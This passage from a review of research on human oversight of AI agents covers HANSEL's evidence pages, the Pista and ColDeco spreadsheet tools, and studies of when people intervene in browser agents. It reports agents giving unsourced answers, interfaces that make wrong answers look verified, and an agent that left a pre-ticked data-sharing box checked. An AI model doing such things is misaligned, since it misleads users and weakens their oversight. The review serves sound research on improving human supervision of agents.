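Zhang and colleagues went through 96 runs by hand to find out how much of a log a checker needs. The runs covered 22 time-consuming questions from the AssistantBench benchmark and 74 tasks on particular websites from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The agents used models from 2025 and had scored about 40% on each benchmark.

Two researchers marked a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. Evidence included the facts the agent used and the searches, filters and sort orders that led to them. The researchers counted consecutive steps at the same web address as one page.

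| Average per run | All | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12.3 | 3.1 (25%) |
| Pages | 5.2 | 2.2 (42%) |

Most of the other steps loaded home pages, scrolled, failed or belonged to plans the agent later gave up. So a person reading the log has to get through about four steps for each one that matters.

But these figures probably overstate how much a checker can skip, because the researchers counted only what supported the agent's answer as evidence. A failed attempt can be a reason to doubt the answer. Suppose a museum's own price page blocked the agent, which then took the price from a travel blog. Only the blog would count as evidence, although many users would want to know about the blocked page. People who used Magentic-UI asked for this kind of information.

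### From the log to a live page

HANSEL works on a finished run, in five steps:

1. It converts the log to a standard format, because different agent frameworks write their logs differently. Each step then has four parts: what the agent saw, its written reasoning, its action and the page's address.
2. It groups consecutive steps at the same address into pages.
3. It gives a language model, GPT-5.4, the user's request, the agent's answer and the list of pages. The model selects the pages needed to trace the answer, and copies out the exact words or settings that matter on each one.
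4. It opens each selected page in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's actions there, such as typing a search, choosing a filter or scrolling.
5. It highlights the selected words and settings in red.

The user can see all the pages side by side in a grid, or go through them one at a time along a timeline. The pages are live, so the user can click, type and scroll in them.

The model that selects the evidence does not judge the answer, and its instructions do not require the evidence to show that the answer is correct. This avoids the problem with Magentic-UI's green check marks, which could make a wrong answer look verified.

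One task was to find the cheapest apartment in Detroit for a student on Apartments.com. The agent correctly chose the student filter and sorted by price, but it searched in Highland Park, a separate small city almost surrounded by Detroit. This is a silent error, since the result was a real apartment with a low rent. In HANSEL, the user sees the location highlighted at the top of the page and can change it to Detroit. The filter and sort order stay the same, so the cheapest apartment in Detroit should appear at the top of the list.

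This helps with both of Norman's gulfs, because the user can see which search the agent ran and can correct it with one edit instead of a new search. But HANSEL highlights correct and incorrect settings in the same red, so the user still has to notice that Highland Park isn't Detroit.

When asked which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia, an agent wrote that it was "Answering using domain knowledge" and did not take the answer from any web page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for such an answer, and their absence would give the user a clear reason to check it.

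### When the model leaves out a page

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's selection with their own labels for the 96 runs. Of the pages the model selected, 80% were evidence (its precision), and it found 86% of all the evidence pages (its recall). The counts calculated from these rates are 227 pages selected, 182 of them evidence, and 29 evidence pages missed. The model could therefore have missed evidence in up to 29 of the 96 runs.

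If the missing page supported a correct answer, the user sees a claim without a source and has to look for one, or rejects a correct answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* suggests that people may reject it. In that study, 162 members of the US public checked answers about science articles. One group saw only three passages that a search method had picked from each article. They took 33 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 46 for people who had the whole article, and were about as accurate. But they accepted only 65% of the answers, although about 70% were correct. The researchers suggest that people may have rejected answers when the passages were not enough to confirm them.

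The omission is worse if the missing page contained the error. Without the search page in the Detroit example, the user might see only the listing for a real apartment at the stated rent, and would probably accept it. HANSEL can't mark the gap, because the model did not identify the page as evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, warns that selectively chosen evidence could be very persuasive. Its participants were fairly alert to this, but the researchers doubt that people would stay alert to it with longer or more complex documents.

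The full log was still available in HANSEL, so users could have found a missing page there, but they rarely opened it. In the trials that ended with a correct answer, they opened the log 5 times with HANSEL and 33 times with the ordinary interface.

### Faster checking by fourteen people

The experiment had 14 participants from a large research university. Seven were in computing or engineering, and the others were in business, economics, law, cognitive science and communication. All had used AI chatbots, but eight had never used an agent. The 14 participants were probably more like ordinary office workers than the technology employees who tested Magentic-UI were, but they were still a fairly select group.

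Each participant did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that showed the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces included the full log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task and could also use their own browser. When the agent's answer was wrong, they had to find and submit the correct one.

| Result (some counts calculated from percentages) | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
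|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7, when the submitted answer was correct | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Correct answers submitted, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| When the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| When the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |

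People were clearly faster with HANSEL, and the difference was about the same when the researchers included trials that ended in a wrong answer. The difference in accuracy was four answers, which was not statistically significant. The published estimate is consistent with anything from HANSEL halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by more than seven.

In screen recordings, people using the ordinary interface often rebuilt the agent's search by hand, which seems to be where their time went. One participant kept switching between the log and the website to repeat the agent's sorting and filtering one step at a time. With HANSEL, people finished half of their successful trials (23 of 46) without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary interface.

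These results are decent evidence that HANSEL saves time, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it, because HANSEL differs from a list of links in several ways. It selects pages, restores their settings, highlights passages and lets people interact with the pages. Screenshots with the same highlights might have saved much of that time, but the experiment did not include them.

Other research on interactive displays has the same limitation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school math problems. Those who could step through a color-coded solution found the exact faulty step 79% to 85% of the time, compared with 66% for those who read plain text. Here people were more accurate but not significantly faster. The interactive versions also had a summary and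 a new layout, so it's unclear how much the interaction itself contributed.

The rise in confidence is a concern because it came without a clear gain in accuracy, as with the new Magentic-UI interface. Some participants only checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted its answer. Highlights may add to the risk of accepting wrong answers. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers about 25% faster when a model had highlighted the key facts, but they recognized only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without highlights. HANSEL's users showed no such drop, perhaps because its highlights were on the original web pages rather than in text the model had written, but with 28 trials per interface, the experiment could easily have missed a drop.

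All eight tasks asked for information or for a particular page, and none changed any data. A researcher was also present throughout, so people may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

### Replaying pages after the data has changed

A live page shows what is there now, which may not be what the agent saw. If a user opens the apartment search a week later and finds a cheaper apartment, either the agent missed it or it is a new listing. A copy of the page saved during the agent's search would show which. *Weblica* (2026), a system for training agents, records the traffic between a browser and a website and can replay it later with no network connection. But a saved copy can return only what somebody recorded, so a user could not change Highland Park to Detroit unless the recording included that search. Microsoft's *Monitor computer use* describes a simpler replay for Microsoft's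 own agents, a series of screenshots.

The problem is harder when the agent itself has changed the data. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a page's temporary state, such as an open menu or the scroll position, from persistent state, such as records on the server. Software can usually restore temporary state by repeating the agent's steps. After a change to persistent state, the earlier pages may no longer exist, so the WebOperator agent stops trying to return to them.

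In the office worker's case, repeating the agent's search for the departing colleague's customers would now list only the ones the agent did not move. That would be a good way to find Acme, but it wouldn't show which customers the agent moved. Repeating every step would be as risky as running the agent again, so a tool like HANSEL would have to stop before the first step that changed anything.

Dihan and colleagues use two rough tests to find such steps. Before a click, their system treats most buttons as risky and links as safe. After the click, it checks the method of the request the browser sent. GET requests normally only fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it. A replay tool could apply the second test before repeating a step if the log included the original requests. Some websites use POST for ordinary searches, so the tool would sometimes stop too early,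 but stopping early is much better than repeating a change.

Repeating even harmless steps doesn't always lead back to the same page. *AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests how phone agents recover from errors, could recreate 65 of 80 error states by repeating the recorded actions. The other 15 needed a saved copy of the whole phone, in some cases because the order of recently used apps had changed. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) reports that in WorkArena, a test environment for business software, the raw page code never matched between sessions. The researchers therefore compared pages only after removing timestamps, record numbers and table rows. This was enough to confirm that the right page was open, but the office worker needs to check the rows.

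A better design for changed records might show the live page next to a copy saved before the change. Software developers already find such comparisons useful. In a study of *Rasoi* (2026), which visualizes a coding agent's changes to a program, one participant who had asked for a more robust system noticed that the agent had also removed a warning sound. For customer records, the comparison could cover only the pages the agent had opened. To find changes anywhere else, the worker would need the application's own history.

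Trying another city in an apartment search changes no records, but changing a customer's owner in the live system does. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that people should be able to check an agent's actions afterwards and undo them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds that some effects are permanent and others can only be made up for, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. Its undo dialog shows which steps it would reverse and marks the effects it cannot reverse. An office worker would need the same information before correcting records inside a tool like HANSEL.

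## Pista: a spreadsheet agent that stops at every step

Pista, an Excel add-in that Sabouri and colleagues presented in April 2026, carries out one step of a task, shows the user what it did, and waits before going on. HANSEL's users, by contrast, see the agent's work only after it is finished. Pista's designers argue that people can oversee an agent properly only if they take part while it works. Two studies from 2023 had already looked at how people check a language model's completed work on tables of data.

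### ColDeco: splitting a generated formula into columns

*COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes an Excel add-in for people who ask a language model for a new column and never see the code behind it. In the main example, an analyst asks for a column of people's initials. The first rows look right, with "CMF" for Christopher Michael Fleming. But two of the eleven people have no middle name, and their cells are empty.

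ColDeco can split the new column into helper columns, which hold intermediate results. One shows the last initial, which is correct in every row. Another shows the first and middle initials together and fails in two rows. When the analyst splits that column again, they find the missing middle names.

ColDeco also groups rows that the code handles the same way and shows one row from each group. Here it shows one of the nine rows that worked and one of the two that didn't, so the analyst doesn't have to scroll through the whole table to find a rare failure. A similar summary of the office worker's customers could separate the ones that moved from the dormant ones that stayed.

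Twenty-four spreadsheet users tried ColDeco, 18 of them at least moderately experienced programmers. They had up to seven minutes to judge each of four generated columns, two correct and two with bugs in a few rows. By a count from the published chart, participants were right about the correct columns 43 times and about the faulty ones only 20 times, out of 48 times each. They misjudged the faulty columns 12 times and ran out of time on the other 16. The faulty columns were also more complicated, which probably explains part of the gap.

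Each participant had helper columns for only two of the four tasks. People liked them, and one called the feature a "show-your-work button", but the study found no clear improvement in their judgments. Six people with helper columns misjudged one faulty column, compared with three without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bug was in the last of a chain of conditions, and people had to split the column four times to reach it.

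### How analysts check an analysis they did not do

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 employees of a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. All had experience with data analysis, but 13 were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming. The participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and look through tables of the original, intermediate and final data.

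In 41 of 52 checks, people began by asking what the AI had done. In 17 of the 31 cases where they noticed a possible problem, they then turned mainly to the data. This is reasonable, but people can miss a problem if the AI's procedure looks sensible and nothing prompts them to look closer, as happened with Magentic-UI.

In one task, the AI had to count how many different products customers had bought in November and then returned, but it counted units instead. One participant looked at the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, and accepted the result because it matched. The participant's expected answer was based partly on the AI's own account, so the comparison could not expose the misunderstanding.

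Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI spelled out how it had interpreted the data. In a task about hotel rankings, for example, the AI wrote that it was assuming, wrongly, that a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. They did not test the effect of stating assumptions separately, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

### Five difficulties with an early version

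Eight people used an early version of Pista for 15 minutes to plan a food warehouse's restocking. That version already paused after each step, highlighted the cells it had changed and let people correct a single step. Participants liked this but still had five kinds of difficulty, which the researchers sorted by gulf.

| Gulf | Difficulty | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questioning the agent's decisions | Three wanted to ask follow-up questions |
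| Evaluation | Seeing how the agent calculated new values | Four said the logic stayed hidden behind the highlighted cells |
| Execution | Editing a step or trying alternatives | Five could not predict what an edit would do to later steps |
| Envisioning | Stating the task and its limits at the start | Three struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions |
| Envisioning | Knowing what to question or what else to try | All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" |

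The last difficulty probably matters most for false acceptance, because someone who doesn't know what to question can approve a wrong step no matter how often the agent stops.

### One formula in Pista

Before starting, Pista shows its planned actions and an editable list of decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps, such as using a pivot table instead of formulas. It bundles smaller operations into these steps because people found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check.

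Suppose a shop owner asks for the total sales of each product, followed by a ranking. In one step, Pista writes this formula next to the first product and copies it down the column:

`=SUMIF(Orders!$B$2:$B$500, A2, Orders!$D$2:$D$500)`

The formula searches column B of the "Orders" sheet for the product named in cell A2 and adds up the matching amounts in column D. Pista's panel shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, with an explanation of what the step does and why. If the shop sells 200 products, the owner can check one formula instead of 200 totals. Sabouri and colleagues use the term "semantic diff" for a display like this, which shows the operation behind a change rather than every cell that changed.

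If the orders continue to row 520, the totals leave out the last 20 sales. To discover this from the panel, the owner must notice the 500 and know that the list is longer. In the earlier experiments on checking spreadsheets by hand, seeing the formulas was not enough to help people find more errors.

An "Ask" button lets the owner ask about the step, and an "Edit" button lets them correct it, for example by typing "include all orders". Pista suggests questions and edits for people who don't know where to begin. If the owner notices the mistake only after Pista has ranked the products, they can return to the formula and edit it. Pista then creates a new branch and redoes the later steps, because the ranking depends on the totals. It keeps the original version, so the owner can switch between the two and compare them.

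Branching is possible because Pista saves the state of the sheet at each step. A live customer system may not keep such copies. Pista also pauses after applying each step, which is fine when the user can go back. The office worker would need the agent to stop before saving, because the application might email customers as soon as their records change.

### What sixteen people gained from the pauses

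Twelve graduate students and four finance professionals tested Pista. All were between 21 and 31 and had used Excel before. Each did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that lacked its special features, made all the changes at once and then wrote a summary. Each task had five requirements, such as a correct lookup formula or the removal of duplicates.

| Average per session | Plain agent | Pista |
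|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues found | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Relevant points in explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Words per prompt | 27.6 | 12.9 |

The last two differences were statistically significant. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the first two, and both are small. On average, people using Pista met 0.15 more of the five requirements per session. Although they had watched the agent work step by step, the finished spreadsheets still failed almost half of the requirements. Pista used Gemini 3.0 Flash, now an older model, and a better one might have made fewer mistakes.

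The number of issues is also hard to interpret. Across all 16 sessions, the averages amount to a total of 34 issues with Pista and 28 with the plain agent. Some of these were pointed out by the tool, not the user. The paper does not report how many issues existed, so readers can't tell what share people missed.

The evidence on comprehension is better. After each task, people explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted each mention of a step, a reason, a formula, an error or a specific cell. Pista's users described more of the procedure and logic, while users of the plain agent mostly talked about errors. The count may favor Pista a little, since its panel had just shown people the formulas and written explanations. But being able to say what a formula does is still useful, especially to someone who has to defend the spreadsheet to a manager.

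Participants also rated Pista as more helpful, and twelve felt more ownership of the result. Many said they trusted it more because they could inspect each step. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Sabouri and colleagues see it as a benefit that participation builds trust, but this is true only if the trust matches the quality of the work. About half of the requirements were unmet, so this participant had good reason to keep checking.

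Ownership could have a similar drawback. Panko's students were far too confident in spreadsheets they had built themselves, and people who approve an agent's steps one by one may become too confident in its work. The Pista study did not measure whether people were more confident in correct results than in wrong ones.

### Taking part or checking afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude from these results that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better tools for reviewing its work afterwards. They also write that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. Some participants said this about themselves. One said the step-by-step explanations drew their attention to a formatting decision they would not have thought to check.

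But the experiment compared Pista with an agent that offered only a summary, not with one that offered better tools for reviewing the finished work. Besides pausing, Pista displayed formulas, explained its steps, answered questions and suggested edits, all of which a tool could do after the agent had finished. To test whether pausing at each step works better than reviewing afterwards, researchers would need to give a second group the same panels for a completed run with the same errors, and compare how many errors each group found.

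*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to improve users' review of an agent's work without involving them in the run. Its system, Trace2Flow, turns the record of a finished run into a graph of connected steps. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, and can run it again. Twenty people aged 18 to 32 who used agents at least weekly reviewed runs with and without the graph. Without the graph, they had a chat window with the agent's final message and a checklist of its progress, and could open the files and sheets the agent had produced.

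With the graph, people judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions, compared with 7 of 23 without it. They also correctly answered 82% of questions about how the agent had done the task, compared with 57% without the graph. A graph can therefore help people understand an agent's work much better and accept fewer wrong results, even if they didn't watch it work. But every run contained an error, so the study could not show whether the graph also made people reject good work.

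Unlike most experiments on checking agents, this one used tasks that changed something, such as adding rows to a Google Sheet. The graph's value depended on the error:

| Error in the run | Correct judgments without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt swapped the articles meant for Slack and for a sheet | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a third list of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
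| The agent added old reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The first two errors were visible in the shape of the graph, as a wrong connection or a missing branch. People had to question a single detail in a CV to find the last one, and the graph helped little. Most people missed the error with the old reviews even with the graph. That error is the closest to the office worker's problem, because it put unwanted entries among correct ones.

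One participant who wrongly accepted a result compared it to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". Norman had used bank records as an example of something people do review. People did best when they compared sources, such as the request and the finished sheet. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in only 1 of the 10 where they looked at the output alone. This may be because more careful people were more likely to compare sources, but an interface could encourage the habit with little effort.

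An earlier study, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, 2024), did vary how closely people took part. In it, 18 experienced Python users worked on data problems that the AI always got wrong at first. Each person used an ordinary chat, a version that laid out the whole analysis for editing, and a version that went one step at a time. People felt more in control with both editable versions. Yet in 31 of the 108 tasks, they said they were done while an error remained (13 with the chat, 10 with the whole plan and 8 with single steps). The trend favors taking part, but it was not statistically significant. One participant felt less need to check the result after inspecting every step, much like the Pista user who became less thorough.

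People may value the chance to intervene even when they don't use it. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested an Excel feature in which users answer questions and agree on a plan with the agent before it starts. The 24 participants worked in fields including healthcare, finance and retail, and used spreadsheets regularly, so they were closer to ordinary office workers than Pista's testers were. Only two edited the plan directly, though 14 praised the ability to do so. Participants preferred planning overall, but their finished workbooks were much the same with or without it. The tasks, such as making a personal budget, had no single right answer, so the study provides little evidence about errors.

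The questions may have been more useful than the editable plan. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and gave 44% of their requirements in those answers. With the ordinary agent, participants gave 41% of their requirements only after they had seen its changes. A question such as "Should dormant customers move too?" would settle the office worker's most important assumption before the agent touched a record. Answering it would take a few seconds, whereas approving every step would use up the attention that people hope to save by delegating. Saving that attention is the main argument for checking afterwards.

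Unlike reviewing the work afterward, taking part gives the worker a chance to stop an action that cannot be undone, such as sending an email to customers.

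## Four ways to supervise a browser agent while it works

Pista stops after each step, so its users can take their time over a formula. Most browser agents keep going, so someone watching one has a few seconds to decide whether to let it continue, pause it or take over. If the office worker sees the agent enter the wrong colleague's name, the worker can prevent the problem by pausing the agent before it clicks "Save". But the worker has to be looking at the right part of the screen at that moment and realize that the name is wrong.

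### When people step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause, override and restart. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars. On these tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. Participants chose the other ten themselves and intervened less, taking an average of 0.9 steps.

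The researchers sorted the participants into four styles of supervision:

| Style | When people stepped in | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Took turns with the agent |
| Hands-off | Rarely | Left most tasks to the agent from start to end |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Gave control back to the agent |

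The number four means little, because the researchers set their sorting method to produce four groups, and 20 people are not many to sort. The reasons people gave for stepping in are more useful. Some corrected a wrong click or freed an agent that was going in circles. Others took over on pages with awkward menus, or stopped the agent before it could repeat a mistake they had already seen. Some discovered a preference only when the agent went against it. For example, people who asked for toothpaste often didn't name a brand until they saw what the agent was about to buy. Someone who reads a trace afterwards can make the same discovery, but only after the order has been placed.

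Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that an agent could ask for help at those points. In a user study, people rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But the models learned from what people did, and people miss mistakes. If nobody had stopped the agent when it skipped the dormant customers, a model trained on those runs would learn that the agent didn't need to ask for help at that point.

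### Fewer problems, but no better at correcting them

People in that study supervised as they liked. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared four set strategies, with 48 participants in a live web environment. It describes each strategy by its delegation structure, which is how the person hands work over to the agent, and its engagement level, which is how closely the person takes part while the agent works. The office worker might hand over the reassignment as a single job, or agree on a plan first and delegate its parts. In either case, they might watch every page or wait for the agent to ask.

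The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions by the agent, but had a less reliable effect on whether they could correct such an action once it was visible. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that remained.

The difference is easier to see with numbers. The share of runs that end with an uncorrected problem is

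share with a problem × (1 − share of problems corrected)

In an invented example, 40 of 100 runs go wrong at some point and the user corrects half of them, which leaves 20 bad results. If a plan reduces the number of runs that go wrong to 20 and the user still corrects half, 10 bad results remain. The plan halves the bad results, but the user is no better at supervising than before. A manager who saw only the results could easily conclude that the staff had learned to catch the agent's errors, and give them riskier work to supervise.

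It is less clear why plans helped. People may have spotted bad plans and fixed them, but I would not assume so, because people readily trusted flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. A plan may also help by giving the agent clearer instructions.

No strategy was best on every subjective rating. The clearest differences between situations were in how much people trusted the agent. Participants' accounts of their decisions may matter more for design. Whether they intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether a risky moment looked like one that called for a decision. A pause button is little help to the office worker if the click that emails 60 customers looks like the ten clicks before it. Chen and colleagues conclude that involving people more is not enough by itself, and that supervision has to help them recognize the decisive moments while they can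 still act.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some web pages are designed to make an important choice look routine, for instance by ticking a consent box in advance or wording a question so that "no" means "yes". Designers call these dark patterns. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. They first tested six agents on the sites without supervision. The best was Operator, an OpenAI agent that is now old.

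Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. The researchers recruited them through social media and word of mouth, and all but one had at least a bachelor's degree. The participants did not know the study was about manipulation. They supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work, which they could pause to think, let play to approve what the agent was doing, or skip to disagree. They could not take over the browser, so the study shows what they noticed and objected to, but not how well they would have corrected the agent's mistakes.

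Tang and colleagues' table shows that supervision improved avoidance in ten of the 16 tasks and worsened it in two. In the other four, people avoided the design every time under both conditions. The paper, however, reports an improvement in 14 tasks.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In its unsupervised test, Operator had avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks, and a person who watches a successful run only has to leave it alone. Supervised avoidance in those tasks was above 90%. In the other five, Operator had stopped to ask the user, so these are the better test of human judgment:

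| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already chosen for the user | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional account presented as required | 40% | 25% |

The average over these five rises from 33% to 54%, although each percentage is based on only 10 to 12 people. The increase fits the researchers' observation that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, and otherwise tended to accept its choices.

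They also avoided some manipulations without recognizing them. Many ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This counted as avoidance and is a safe habit, but it leaves the work undone. An office worker who stopped the agent at every surprise would prevent many errors but might still have to reassign the customers by hand.

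### Two panels and one pair of eyes

The display had two panels, one with the agent's plan in text and one with the page as the agent acted on it. Eight participants described switching between them, and they often missed actions because the page changed quickly. Some stopped watching the page and followed only the text.

Neither panel showed why the agent made its choices, and thirteen people said they had to guess. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Guessing the agent's reasons takes attention that the person could have given to the page.

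Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Four participants admitted looking only at the item the agent selected, and two inspected only the tab it had opened. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, people answered no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. This small difference is odd because people avoided more of the manipulation when supervising.

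For the office worker, this narrowing matters more than the switching. The worker's eyes follow the agent's cursor over the customers it is about to reassign, while the dormant customers it leaves alone are elsewhere in the list or hidden behind a filter.

More text might not help much. In the first part of the study, two of the weaker agents noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information. One wrote that it did not need to interact with the box because it was already checked. An interface that displayed this sentence would have warned the supervisor only if they read that line. Even among the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several said they skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because it took too much time or attention.

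Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, marking the relevant items on the page itself so that people need to watch only one place. The recordings left out the long waits of a real run. Someone supervising a live agent would have more time to look around between actions, but also more chance to get bored and look away.

### Working out when the agent should ask

An agent that stops at well-chosen moments would save people from watching all the time. Zhou and colleagues tried to calculate those moments. In their preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look even when they could take control of the agent.

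The researchers saw the same cycle in most runs. The user checks the agent's work by comparing the latest screenshot with what they expected. If something is wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning until they find the first bad one. Then they correct the agent, and it redoes the work from that step.

Checking often takes time even when nothing is wrong, while checking rarely means longer searches and more work to redo. Let step i be the last one the user has verified, and suppose the next check comes after step j. If every step takes equally long, the expected time needed to finish the task correctly is

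T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

- **C** is the time for one check, **D** the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, **F** the time to explain the correction, and **R** the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- **P** is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right.
- **Q(m)** is the chance that the first error is at step m. The sum runs over all steps from i + 1 to j.
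- **V(x)** is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step x.

The program starts from the last step, which the user always checks, and works backwards to find the j that minimizes T for each i. It leaves out the time of the agent's original run, which is the same for every schedule.

In this invented example, an agent takes eight steps. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 2 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The user checks either only at the end or after steps 4 and 8. In both cases, the user checks again after each repair. The table omits the time spent explaining the correction because it is the same either way.

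| First error | Check at the end only | Checks after steps 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 164 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Step 7 | 74 seconds | 76 seconds |
| None | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

An extra check saves 70 seconds if the first error is anywhere in the first half, because it catches the error before the agent builds four more steps on it. It adds 2 seconds if the error comes later and 10 if there is none. Ignoring the chance of a second error, the extra check saves about 25 seconds on average if the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, the figure Zhou and colleagues used for online shopping. If the agent gets 99% of steps right, it adds about 6.5 seconds on average. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule at 99% was a single check at the end.

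The experiment had 48 participants from a university community and used a simulated agent, so that every run took the same time and failed in a planned way. The tasks were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and cooking in a video game. With the calculated checks, people finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. As in the example, the benefit depended on where the error was. The checks reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Each check was also 38% quicker, since people had only the latest steps to think about.

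Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error, which favors frequent checks. With a more reliable agent, the saving would shrink and could turn into a loss.

### What the timing model leaves out

In the formula, a user who looks at a wrong state always recognizes it, but in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 runs. Two of these runs were hotel bookings in which what counted as an error was debatable. In the other three, from the cooking game, people saw that something was wrong but missed the original mistake, because the agent had kept going and they expected it to correct itself. The main experiment measured time and preferences, and its published results do not include how many errors people missed.

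This model includes no penalty for missing an error. But a missed error can make later checks worse, because once the user confirms a step, the program treats all earlier steps as correct and never sends the user back to them. Suppose the agent sets a filter at step 2 that hides dormant customers, and asks for confirmation after step 4. The worker sees a list of the departing colleague's customers, finds nothing wrong, and confirms. If the final result later looks odd, the program will have the worker look for the cause from step 5 onward.

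Another assumption in the model is that people check as carefully the twentieth time as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource, with each approval request using up some of it, and shows that too many requests can make an agent less safe. The best schedule for a tired user might therefore have fewer checks than the one that minimizes time.

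Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the formula should account for more than time, and propose adding financial and other harm. They also suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the customer records, one required check before "Save" would probably help more than several well-timed ones earlier.

### Does watching close the gulf of evaluation?

Watching helps most with the first of Norman's three steps, perceiving what happened. The agent has to open the departing colleague's list to change it, so the worker can see the old owners before the reassignment overwrites them.

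Interpreting an agent's actions is hardly easier live than afterwards, as the thirteen people who had to guess at Operator's reasons found. Users also need the same knowledge to compare the result with what they wanted. Watching can prompt people to decide what they want, as it did for the toothpaste buyers, but it also gives them only the few seconds before a click to judge, instead of a quiet moment after the run.

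Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people can sustain this kind of supervision. They accept that watching live can reveal mistakes early, but argue that agents produce more material than anyone can follow, and that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on decades of research on automation, and much of its evidence on agents comes from software developers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving people less to follow. An interface would group the agent's actions by goal and ask the user to step in when the terms of the job change, rather than to approve each action.

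It is still unclear whether people catch more errors by watching a run than by reviewing it later. Tang's team compared supervising with doing the task oneself, and Zhou's compared schedules by time. Reviewing later also has problems, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a better trace made people more confident but not clearly more accurate.

If the worker can undo the change, a copy of the old customer list would probably work as well as watching the agent, because it preserves what a live viewer sees and the worker can study it at their own pace. If the worker can't undo the change, the agent should stop before saving and show how many customers it will move and which ones it won't.

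## Coding agents: what their reports omit and what programmers miss

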